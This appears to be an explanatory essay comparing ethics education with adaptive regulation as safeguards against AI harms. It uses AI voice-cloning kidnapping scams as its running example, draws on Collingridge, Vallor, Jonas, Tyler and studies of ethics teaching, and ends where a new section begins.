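# Values and Ethics Education or Adaptive Regulation as a Safeguard Against AI

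## What are the two disputes about values, rules and adaptation?

Ethics education and adaptive regulation are two proposed ways to protect a society from harm by artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of ethics education hold that a society must rebuild its shared values before technical rules can do much good. Supporters of adaptive regulation reply that companies have already tried ethics without enforcement, and they prefer rules that experts write and then revise as the technology changes. A separate dispute is over whether to act on the AI systems themselves or on the banks, schools, courts and households that have to cope with them.

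A common telephone fraud makes the options easier to compare. A woman in California answered a call and heard what she thought was her 37-year-old daughter's voice. The caller claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped the daughter, demanded $20,000 and played a recording of the voice crying. The mother wired $5,400 and travelled to a meeting place, where her daughter never appeared. She called her daughter's own number only after that, and found her safe at work. Criminals had copied the voice with AI, which requires about three seconds of clean audio, according to Townhall's *Scammers Can Use Your Loved One's Voice to Extort You for Cash* (2026). The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count AI-related scams separately. It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those totals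 include forged identity documents and fake social profiles, so the share from cloned voices is unknown.

Someone who believes in moral education would try to prevent losses like this woman's $5,400 long before the call, with schooling that leaves fewer people willing to rob a frightened parent and fewer engineers willing to sell them the tools. Civic education would give the parent a habit to fall back on. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026) passes on the Better Business Bureau's advice that families agree on a secret "safe word" and call the relative back on a number they trust. The voice researcher in Arshad (2026), *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, also recommends a safe word, because a familiar voice lowers the listener's defences.

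The company that sells the cloning tool could adopt a code of ethics and promise to copy a voice only with the speaker's consent. A regulator could make this compulsory by licensing cloning services or requiring proof of consent before the software runs. The bank could hold large transfers for a day, which would have given the mother time to reach her daughter.

None of these measures would stop every such fraud. A criminal can look for a tool whose makers never signed the code or fall outside the regulator's reach. A delay on transfers would not have helped David Hutton of Bedford, New Hampshire, who handed $15,000 in cash to a courier after hearing his son's cloned voice. In another case that Townhall describes, the scammer told an 82-year-old woman not to let the bank tellers know why she was withdrawing money.

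### Values or rules

The dispute over values and rules is partly about which should come first and partly about whether conscience or compulsion is the more effective safeguard once both exist. The *values-first view* concerns the order. It holds that people must rebuild shared values and moral education before, or as a condition of, effective technical regulation of AI. Someone can think that values matter a great deal and still see no reason to delay regulation until they are rebuilt.

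*Ethics governance* means steering AI by principles, codes, ethics boards and voluntary pledges that no court or regulator enforces. It is possible to support ethics governance without holding the values-first view, or the reverse, although people often treat the first as the second put into practice. An advocate of moral education may want a generation of better schooling and think little of a list of principles on a company's website, while the company can publish that list without any opinion about the moral state of society.

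Lawyers have a broader term, "soft law". Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, uses it in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for measures that set out substantive expectations which government does not directly enforce. These include technical standards and certification schemes as well as ethical codes. Marchant lists several ways to enforce them indirectly. For instance, an insurer can require a company to have a risk-management programme before covering it, and a funder can tie grants to a code of conduct.

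More soft law for AI appeared within months of his paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) surveyed statements by governments, companies and international bodies, including the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the non-binding principles that G20 ministers derived from them. They left open, among other questions, whether anyone could enforce such statements.

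Marchant defends soft law as a second-best solution but acknowledges its defects. Only responsible companies comply, the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and some organisations use a code to appear to be working on a problem they are ignoring. This last practice is usually called *ethics washing*, which means displaying ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing what one builds or sells. For example, a voice-cloning company might publish a consent policy but never check for consent.

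*Adaptive governance* means rules whose makers plan from the start to monitor and revise them, either on a schedule or when set conditions occur. For example, a regulator might require cloning services to check for consent, count fraud complaints every quarter, and tighten the check whenever losses pass a stated figure. *Technocratic governance* is government in which experts and specialised agencies, more than elected bodies or the public, set the rules. The two often go together, since somebody has to read the complaints and know what to change, but a parliament can review its own statute every two years, and an expert agency can leave a rule unchanged for decades.

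### At the source or downstream

The second dispute uses terms from climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and building sea walls is adaptation. For AI, *mitigation* means reducing risk at its source, by changing which capabilities companies develop, how they safeguard them and who can use them. *Adaptation* means changing the rest of society so that a given AI capability, spread to a given degree, does less harm. A safe word, for example, lowers the chance that the fraud succeeds without changing how good or common the cloning software is.

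Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, although they call mitigation "capability-modifying interventions". They divide adaptation by the stage it interrupts in the chain from use to harm to wider damage. They want adaptation alongside mitigation. Climate policy already combines the two, and they cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. They complain that work on the most advanced AI has concentrated on mitigation.

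Much of the disagreement is about time. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developers to many users, and falling costs speed it up. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. One estimate put the computing cost of training it at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another firm, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The *adaptation buffer* is the time defenders have to prepare between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. The buffer has run out for voice cloning, because ordinary criminals already have the tool.

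*Resilience* is a society's capacity to adapt, as distinct from its current defences. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as the ability to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. A country with no plan against cloned voices could still be resilient if its banks, police and schools could produce one quickly.

The two disputes are independent, so they make a grid with four cells.

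| | At the source (mitigation) | Downstream (adaptation) |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Ethics training for developers: engineers learn to ask whose voice their tool copies and who could suffer | Public education: families learn to agree on a safe word and to call back |
| Rules | Safeguard requirements: a cloning service must obtain proof of the speaker's consent | Incident response and compensation: a bank must freeze a suspect payment and refund the victim |

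Public education is both a values measure and an adaptation measure, so anyone who supports adaptation is already committed to some education, and teaching the public values also helps society adapt. In the older case of road safety, Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in pedestrian deaths to a rule (speed limits) and part to education (safety campaigns), neither of which changed the car.

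Adaptation also involves more compulsion than the word suggests. KRCU explains that the rules of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, make a call with an AI voice illegal unless the recipient has agreed to it or the caller is exempt. This is a downstream measure because it restricts a use of voice cloning rather than the capability itself.

The values row combines moral education, such as teaching a person to be honest, with something closer to a practical skill, such as teaching a person to hang up and call back. The second belongs to *AI literacy*, the knowledge and judgement needed to use AI, recognise its errors and manipulation, and decide when not to use it. The two are worth separating because success with one would be weak evidence for the other.

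AI literacy also requires more than familiarity with the tools. In a 2026 study of 4,100 American adults by Fred Heiding and colleagues, reported in TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, regular users of AI were no better at identifying synthetic voices than people who had never used it. Up to 36.1% of participants said that they would comply with a fake "relative in distress" call or were unsure. The researchers asked people what they would do rather than observing them, so the figure measures susceptibility, not the rate of successful fraud.

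"Adaptive governance" describes how a rule changes over time, while "adaptation" describes where a measure acts. A consent requirement for cloning services that a regulator revises every year is adaptive governance, but it is mitigation rather than adaptation because it acts at the source. A compensation law that nobody has amended in twenty years is adaptation without adaptive governance. A policy can also be both, as when a regulator uses each year's fraud figures to adjust the length of a bank's delay.

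### The Collingridge dilemma

All sides in these disputes draw on an argument from the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that the effects exist or are coming and can still change the technology. These conditions seldom hold together, because when change is still easy, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

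His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage, but by then many other technologies depended on the car and would have had to change with it.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help much. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. People can discover mistakes in such decisions quickly and cheaply, and undo them at little expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that corrigibility itself costs money, and a planner who cannot predict a technology's effects cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy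 concluded that planners are not limited to total ignorance or knowledge that comes too late, because most technologies allow some prediction. Forecasts about the electric car in 1990, for example, could draw on decades of experience with cars.

Voice cloning seems to fit Croy's account better than Collingridge's. Impersonation is an obvious use for a tool that copies voices, even if no one could have estimated the losses in advance.

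Both camps can cite the dilemma. Supporters of mitigation can use it to argue for acting before a technology becomes entrenched, and supporters of adaptation can answer that many harms will only become visible after the technology spreads. Adaptive governance in effect tries to make the rules themselves correctable. On the values side, according to Genus and Stirling, writers on "responsible innovation" hold that society can overcome the dilemma if researchers reflect on their purposes and consult the public early. Collingridge's work fits less comfortably with technocratic governance, since his remedies included reducing the dogmatism of experts.

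### The pacing problem

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of law to move more slowly than technology. It is easily confused with the Collingridge dilemma, which is about knowledge. Solving one would not solve the other; for example, a legislature that could pass a law overnight would still not know which effects to legislate against.

Much of the work on the subject comes from Marchant and his colleagues at Arizona State. Marchant argued in a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) that science was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts had slowed in recent decades. Lawmakers sometimes write delay into the law. The US Congress obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to update the federal ozone standard periodically, but the same statute's requirements for meeting the standard made no allowance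 for changes to it.

Marchant's remedies in that chapter already include many of the tools of adaptive governance, such as sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, compulsory periodic reviews, and management strategies that use feedback to change course. In a later chapter, he and Lyn Gaudet warn that legislators often renew expiring rules without looking at them carefully. His view had not changed much by 2024, when he said in an ASU News interview, *Exploring the intersection of law and technology*, that technology will always outrun legal text and that lawyers must therefore write rules that are easy to modify.

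The same problem can serve as an argument against binding rules. In April 2018 the British House of Lords recommended an ethical code for AI instead of AI-specific legislation, partly because of testimony, quoted by Marchant, that a detailed law could be nearly out of date by the time it was enacted. People can adopt and revise a code faster than a statute, but the ethical thinking behind it may not keep up with the technology. Peter French, the philosopher who wrote the foreword to the 2011 volume, argued that ethics, like law, lags far behind technological change. He pointed out that to apply the rule of the greatest happiness for the greatest number, people have to know whom a technology will affect and how, and they usually know neither when the technology is new.

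## Why do some people think values must come before regulation?

French's remark that ethics lags behind technology looks like a reason not to rely on ethics. Supporters of the values-first view treat it as a description of what needs repair. They think people govern AI badly because their values have not kept up with their power, and they expect laws written by the same people to have the same fault. Their reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

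1. AI systems carry the values of the people who build them, pay for them, use them and supply their data.
2. Those values are in a bad state, with too much weight on power, speed and profit.
3. Laws work only if most of the people who write, enforce and obey them believe in what the laws are for.
4. Education, by families and communities as well as schools, can improve people's values.
5. Therefore a society must rebuild its values before technical regulation can make AI safe.

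Premises 2 and 4 come mainly from religious writers and philosophers of character. Premise 1 has its own literature on machines that learn from human behaviour, and premise 3 draws on research into why people obey the law.

### The religious version

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is the most prominent recent text in this debate. An encyclical is a papal letter that sets out Catholic teaching, in this case on protecting the human person in the time of AI. Leo writes that the issue is not limited to regulation (paragraph 5) and that regulating AI is insufficient (paragraph 110).

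Leo's diagnosis, in paragraphs 92 to 96, relies on an idea from *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical on the environment that his predecessor Francis published in 2015. Francis described a "technocratic paradigm", a habit of treating nature and people as material to control and use. This is different from technocratic governance, since a country with no expert agencies could still have the habit if its voters and companies judged every question by efficiency. Leo adds in paragraph 94 that a society can make technical progress without moral progress, which is close to premise 2. He turns to premise 4 in paragraphs 139 to 147, where he calls for an educational alliance.

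Leo thinks that law and moral formation each fall short without the other, and he does not ask legislators to wait, although on those passages alone he would count as a values-first thinker. In paragraph 106 he writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and he asks for legal frameworks and independent oversight. In paragraph 107 he says that a more moral AI is not enough either if a few people determine the morality. The date he chose fits this reading. According to the Vatican, he signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that letter, Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution by both appealing to employers' consciences and defending the state's duty to protect workers.

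The investor Nicole Brachetti Peretti makes a largely secular case in TIME's *AI Regulation is Not Enough. We Need AI Morals* (2025). She accepts that rules are necessary to limit harm and deter abuse, but argues that they cannot determine what kind of world people should build. Since companies build what investors fund, she wants "ethical due diligence" to become as routine as financial due diligence. An investor in a voice-cloning company would ask what behaviour the product encourages and whom it leaves behind before asking how large the market is. However, nothing in her proposal compels investors to ask these questions before funding a company.

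### The virtue-ethics version

Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with the character traits people need to live well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied it to new technology in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) and argued that a good future requires better humans as well as better technologies.

Vallor prefers character to rules for much the same reason French gave for the lag in ethics. In her *Introduction* (2016), she describes "acute technosocial opacity", people's inability to see what life with their own technology will be like. Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their students' children would face roughly the same moral situations as their students, but modern people can't make that assumption, which weakens the two best-known modern theories of ethics. Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.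 Someone who applies this test to constant surveillance has to know who controls the recordings, who can see them and what happens to them later. Utilitarians, who follow the greatest-happiness rule, run into the difficulty French described. John Stuart Mill admitted that their method depends on centuries of accumulated experience, and Vallor doubts how much of that experience still applies.

She concludes that a society should train people to judge well in situations it cannot predict. The "technomoral virtues" she wants them to learn are existing moral capacities adapted to a fast-changing environment, and she compares them to a blind man's cane. Her proposal fits well with Collingridge's corrigible decisions, since somebody has to notice a mistake and be willing to admit it.

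Vallor also identifies a difficulty in her own position, which she calls the bootstrapping problem. People who lack technomoral wisdom have trouble seeing that they lack it, so they may never pay for the education that would supply it. Her proposed solution is a loop in which traditional moral education motivates some people to design better technologies, those technologies encourage better habits, and people with better habits design still better technologies.

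Education is the first step in Vallor's loop, which is the closest any of these writers comes to saying what should come first. But she ranks education ahead of new gadgets, not ahead of law. She also writes that the virtues will need active support from local and global institutions, and law is one form of that support. For example, an engineer who worries about cloned voices has a stronger position in a meeting if the law already requires proof of consent.

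In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor turned to systems that learn from data about people. According to Graeff's summary in *The AI Mirror book review* (2025), the chief threat is that people will leave hard moral decisions to AI and so lose their ability to make them. This would make premise 2 more urgent, because poor judgement would get worse with every year of use. Daniel Story, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, is less worried. In *Review of The AI Mirror* (2024), he points out that people usually correct their confusions about a technology once it becomes familiar. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in the faked photographs of the Cottingley fairies, but later generations learned, without any new virtues, what a photograph can prove.

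Story's example answers only part of the worry. The public had to learn a fact about cameras, but Vallor fears that people will lose a skill by not using it, and familiarity could make that worse. Familiarity doesn't reliably teach people the facts either, as Fred Heiding and colleagues found when they tested regular AI users on synthetic voices.

Vallor writes little about regulation in either of her books, and she does not explain what a legislature should do while its citizens acquire wisdom. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in *The AI Mirror*, a review for business ethicists, note that she offers little guidance on AI governance, though they warn against asking too much of one book.

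Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, applies the approach to people who work in AI. He calls four basic virtues (justice, honesty, responsibility and care) the precondition for ethical decisions in their work. He adds prudence and fortitude, which help people resist hidden psychological pressures that undermine good intentions. This precondition concerns individual decisions, so a company whose staff had none of these virtues could still obey a law against selling cloned voices without consent, even if its only motive was to avoid a fine.

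### Jonas and the need for public policy

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that all earlier ethics concerned people who shared a time and a place. "Love thy neighbor as thyself", for example, is about how to treat a person nearby, and the good or harm follows soon after the act. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, last for generations and accumulate, often irreversibly. People's power to act now also exceeds their ability to predict the results, so Jonas held that they have a duty both to seek knowledge and to recognise their ignorance.

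Jonas later put the new obligation into a single command in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In the wording given in transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". To make this practical, he recommended what he called a heuristics of fear. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* explains that it has an intellectual part and an emotional part. Forecasters should work out in vivid detail what a new technology might do, and people should educate their feelings until the possible misfortunes of future generations move them to act. This is a demanding form of moral education, because information alone would not achieve it.

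Yet Jonas gives one of the better arguments against waiting for individual virtue. He wrote that the aggregate of many people's actions matters, not what "you or I" do. A kind, honest and careful driver still adds to the exhaust fumes, which come from millions of such drivers. Jonas therefore held that morality must enter the making of things "in the form of public policy". His two models of responsibility were the parent, who has it by nature, and the statesman, who chooses it. In Jonas's account, the statesman relies on values to decide what policy is for, but has no reason to postpone the policy until everyone shares those values.

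### AI as a copy of its culture

A newer argument for premise 1 depends on how modern AI works. In *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*, the AI researcher De Kai, who sat on Google's short-lived ethics council, argues that nobody can make AI ethical by building rules into it. He gives three reasons. First, ethical principles constantly conflict with one another. Second, AI systems mostly communicate, and it is very hard to tell whether a given message will harm someone. Third, modern systems learn from the culture around them, so he thinks people can't hardwire ethics into them any more than into children.

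Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google's research division X, described AI in his book *Scary Smart* (2021) as a child with extraordinary powers and everyone who uses the internet as one of its parents. He concluded that if AI learns from what people do online, they should behave better there.

Vallor makes a related argument by comparing AI to a mirror that reflects "our virtues and our vices", in a passage quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*. But AI reflects only what people thought worth recording, and Smith and Bakiner stress her point that the data do not represent all humans. A system trained on such data will inherit the values of those who wrote and published the most, which may differ from those of society as a whole.

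How much a system inherits also depends on how its developers train it after the first stage. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing, and at this stage the comparison with a child absorbing its culture is reasonable. Developers then deliberately train the model's behaviour. A well-documented early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described by Long Ouyang and colleagues in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own answers, then used the results to adjust GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original with 175 billion. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the adjusted models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than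 GPT-3, but the researchers found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

The training text therefore did not settle how the model behaved, though some of what the model had absorbed survived the correction. This weakens the case for Gawdat's remedy, because one person's politeness adds almost nothing to a collection of text that spans decades, while 40 contractors and the people who wrote their instructions changed the model's behavior within one project. De Kai could reply that this kind of training is upbringing rather than hardwiring, and that the trainers pass on their own culture. That seems right, but it means that a few companies' values matter most, which is the situation Leo warned about in paragraph 107. A legislature can impose obligations on a company far more easily than it can improve the conduct of everyone on the internet.

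The culture-copy argument does not cover deliberate misuse. A voice-cloning tool trained only on recordings of good people would copy a daughter's voice for a kidnapper just as well as one trained on anyone else.

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher and interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reaches premise 1 without relying on training data. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), he coined "us-washing" for the habit of blaming AI to feel innocent. He compares it to scapegoating, in which a community puts its own faults onto an animal. His example is a notice he saw taped to a cash register at a railway station, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who had already turned a smile into a procedure should not be surprised to have invented chatbots that offer condolences. He blames consumers as well as producers, because people had learned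 to treat one another as instruments before the chatbots arrived.

Harcourt traces the point further back in *Beyond Regulation*. Factory owners tried to reduce workers to machines long before they had robots, and administrators had long hoped to replace judgement with the mechanical application of rules. Training AI systems deliberately does not weaken this version of the argument, because the purposes he describes also determine what companies train their systems to do.

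Harcourt's essays, however, complicate any hope of repairing values. He insists that the pursuit of profit is itself a human value, so there is no pure set of human values for a society to recover. He also thinks that technology changes what people want. A king of Prussia, probably Friedrich Wilhelm III, is said to have asked why it mattered whether one reached Potsdam a few hours earlier or later. The railways came anyway, and people began to want speed for its own sake. If AI has a similar effect, a society could rebuild its values only for them to change again. How fast values change, and in response to what, are empirical questions.

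### Does law rest on conscience?

The main support for premise 3 comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he and his team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again about a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience, reported breaking the law less often. This held after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their own moral view of an offence also strongly influenced whether they committed it.

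This is good evidence that fear of punishment is only part of why laws work, and that a regulator who relied on fines alone would need many inspectors. But Tyler studied what individuals said about their own minor offences, so his findings may not apply to AI companies or criminal gangs. A company that trains AI has lawyers and shareholders and may treat a fine as a business cost, while a gang that clones voices from abroad has already decided to break the law.

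Legitimacy is also different from shared values. A driver can think a speed limit foolish and still accept that the city had the right to set it. Tyler found that this acceptance depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities had treated them fairly, and less on whether they got the result they wanted. Police, courts and regulators provide fair treatment when they apply the law, so some of the conscience on which law rests comes from experience of the law. On this evidence, premise 3 holds only in a weaker form, which is that laws work better when people accept the authority behind them.

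### Necessary, sufficient or first

The conclusion that values must come before regulation is easy to confuse with the claims that values are necessary and that they are sufficient.

Premises 1 and 3 support the claim that some values are necessary. A rule has to protect something, and a legislator who requires consent for voice cloning must already believe that people should control the use of their own voices. Somebody also has to enforce the rule without taking bribes. Existing societies meet these conditions to some extent, which is why their laws on food and aircraft work despite widespread greed. A supporter who wants to show that these societies need a moral reconstruction before they can regulate AI would have to add that present values are too poor for AI laws to work. Leo, Vallor and Jonas all think present values are inadequate, but none of them argues that they are too poor for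 that.

None of these writers claims that values are sufficient. Premise 3 does not imply this, and neither does premise 4, since even excellent education would leave some criminals, and one criminal can phone thousands of parents. As Jonas saw, well-meaning people also cause harm they did not foresee, or harm that arises only when their actions combine. Competition can push a conscientious company to do what its rivals do.

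The claim that values must come first in time does not follow from the four premises, because all of them could be true and it could still be better to legislate at once. A supporter also needs to show that rules made now would be useless or harmful, and that education could take effect before the damage is done. The second is hard to believe if education means schooling, since a child who starts school at six in 2026 will be 22 in 2042. Adult courses are quicker, but judging whether they change conduct requires looking at the studies of ethics teaching.

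A more interesting argument is that early rules would do harm. People with distorted values might write those values into law, which would then protect those values. For example, an official who shares the old administrative dream that Harcourt describes might write AI rules that reward the removal of human judgement. This danger is real, but it applies to education as much as to law, because the people who would write the new curriculum grew up in the same society as those who would write the statute. This is Vallor's bootstrapping problem again. A flawed society that can begin to improve its schools can also begin to improve its laws.

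The premises do support a weaker conclusion, that regulation will achieve less than it could until people's values improve, so a society should work on both. Leo and Jonas say nearly this, and Vallor's appeal to institutions is compatible with it, but this conclusion does not justify delaying regulation.

### Whose values?

The pluralism objection is that people disagree about morality, so someone would have to decide which "shared values" to rebuild. It applies mainly to premise 4, because teachers cannot improve values without a standard for what counts as better.

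De Kai himself raises the problem that people disagree about values. He asks what an AI should do if it is steering a vehicle towards five people and could turn it onto a track where it would hit one, and he notes that humans are split on the answer. He also mentions the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has collected over 100 million decisions about such cases. Players from different cultures favoured slightly different trade-offs. He adds that in November 2023 even the handful of people who ran OpenAI could not agree on the right goals for AI, and the company nearly collapsed.

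A state that was sure of the right values might also force them on everyone. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas took this possibility seriously enough to ask whether Marxist governments, with their central planning and austere morality, could restrain technology better than capitalist ones. He granted them some advantages in theory, but found that in practice they worshipped technology too.

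One reply is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The American philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic may condemn the cloned kidnapping call as an offence against human dignity, a Confucian as an abuse of the bond between parent and child, and a utilitarian because of the suffering it causes, yet all three can vote for the same consent law. Vallor similarly calls a plurality of ethical outlooks both inevitable and desirable, and asks for a common framework for them. She builds hers from Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist sources, according to the review of *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), a paper on technology design that draws on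 Catholic social teaching, also maintains that all or most virtue traditions share some virtues.

Jonas's imperative shows how such a consensus could work. According to the publisher's description of his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas based the imperative on a secular doctrine about nature and human existence so that it would not depend on religious faith. It still depends on metaphysics, since for Jonas only metaphysics can justify the step from what is to what ought to be (Theis, 2019, *The Ethics of Responsibility*). Many people will reject the metaphysics but can still think it wrong to leave their grandchildren an uninhabitable planet.

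An overlapping consensus may be too general to settle specific cases. Almost everyone values honesty and opposes fraud, but people may disagree about whether a widow should be able to buy a copy of her husband's voice, or whether a parody of a politician needs the politician's consent. Regulators have to decide such cases even when people agree only on the general values.

The other reply is that people who disagree about the answer can agree on how to reach one. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued in *Justice Is Conflict* (2000) that people with opposed ideas of the good can still accept that both sides should be heard. Tyler's results give this some support, since his respondents tended to accept unwelcome decisions when they thought the procedure was fair. In the case of the widow, a legislature could hold hearings, vote on a rule and let the losers try again at the next election.

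This is the more useful reply for a regulator, but it means giving up the claim that values must come before regulation. Hearings, votes and appeals are legal institutions, so a society that relies on them must have law before it has moral agreement. These procedures do require some values, such as honesty in counting votes and a willingness to lose, and someone has to teach them to children. But that is a smaller task than rebuilding a society's morality, and schools can begin it while parliament debates the bill.

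## Does teaching ethics change how engineers and students behave?

Of the premises behind the values-first view, the claim that education can improve people's values is the easiest to test, because universities already teach ethics to many future engineers. Researchers have measured four different outcomes of this teaching. For a developer at a voice-cloning company, they would be:

- *Knowledge*: she can state what her profession's code of ethics requires.
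- *Moral reasoning*: she can explain whom the tool might hurt and weigh that against its benefits.
- *Stated intention*: she writes on a questionnaire that she would refuse to release the tool without a consent check.
- *Observed behaviour*: she refuses when her manager asks her to release it.

Ethics teaching could have helped the mother in California who wired $5,400 to criminals only if it had changed how engineers behaved. Most research on ethics teaching measures only knowledge, reasoning and intentions, because a questionnaire can cover these in half an hour, while a study of behaviour needs records of what people did.

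### Knowledge and moral reasoning

The results for knowledge and reasoning are fairly encouraging. In a 2017 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences, Watts and colleagues combined the results of 66 studies, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. They found sizeable benefits and considerable improvement over the previous decade. This fits with *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), which covered 26 evaluations and reported a modest overall effect.

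However, these benefits may not extend to conduct. The philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer point out in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) that Watts and colleagues did not try to assess behaviour. Almost all the studies available to them measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of professional standards. Some used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read moral dilemmas and say which considerations matter most in resolving them. Students who have just spent a term discussing dilemmas ought to do better on such a test, even if the course does not change how they behave at work.

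The design of a course also seems to matter. Among the science courses, mixing online and face-to-face teaching worked best, and online teaching was most effective when it only explained rules. In business ethics, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) reports that focused professional workshops were especially effective, but that many of the outcome measures had considerable problems. However, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction*, which analysed 25 business programmes, found a minimal impact on perceptions, behaviour and awareness.

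All this advice on design is provisional. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online*, a 2024 paper, explains that courses with different goals often have similar names and that many published studies omit essential details of their methods. It describes the effects in most studies as modest at best, though programmes may be improving.

Some computing departments have stopped relying on a separate ethics course. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, philosophers teach short modules in ordinary computer science courses. The philosopher and the course instructor choose an ethical question that the technical material raises, and the philosopher usually spends a class session on it and sets a related exercise. Stanford has a similar programme. In a course on speech technology, for example, students who have just learned how a system copies a voice could debate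 what counts as the speaker's consent, then describe how their own software would check for it. The aim is for students to see such questions as part of engineering.

Evaluations of embedded teaching have relied mainly on surveys of whether students found a module interesting and relevant, and how confident they feel about discussing ethical problems. A student could respond positively on every point and still leave a consent check out of the first product she works on.

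Confidence after ethics training may even be a bad sign. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* cites evidence that training in research ethics can make people overconfident about handling ethical problems. The paper's own intervention, meant to discourage scientists from such practices, did not have the predicted effect and instead seemed to encourage participants to rationalise.

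### Stated intentions and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The ACM says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does.

Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on problems developers had posted in an online forum, and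 chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

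This experiment is weaker evidence against ethics teaching than it may appear. With 168 participants, it could easily have missed a small effect. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with nothing. Some dilemmas were too easy to leave much room for improvement. For example, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office rather than take company data home on a personal drive. In other fields, several studies have found that people make fewer unethical decisions when they have a code, though others found no effect. Still, the experiment shows that a company should not expect much from handing its developers the ACM code to read.

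McNamara and colleagues found a more promising result by accident when they asked participants, after the dilemmas, whether any of the stories had reminded them of the news. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 students were. The researchers suggest that teachers could connect developers' decisions with well-known disasters. But students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. In a press release from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill called it admirable for the ACM to keep its code up to date, but said the profession now had to ask what else it could do to promote ethical behaviour.

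The experiment also measured only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues chose this method partly because the software engineering researchers they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss their own ethical decisions. Such answers may reveal little about conduct. In the 2020 experiment by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, students said how much they planned to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food, and the researchers later compared their answers with records of their food purchases. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.22 between these intentions and meat purchases. Students with stronger intentions bought somewhat less meat, but intentions accounted for only about 5% of the variation in purchases.

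### Observed behaviour and the price of lunch

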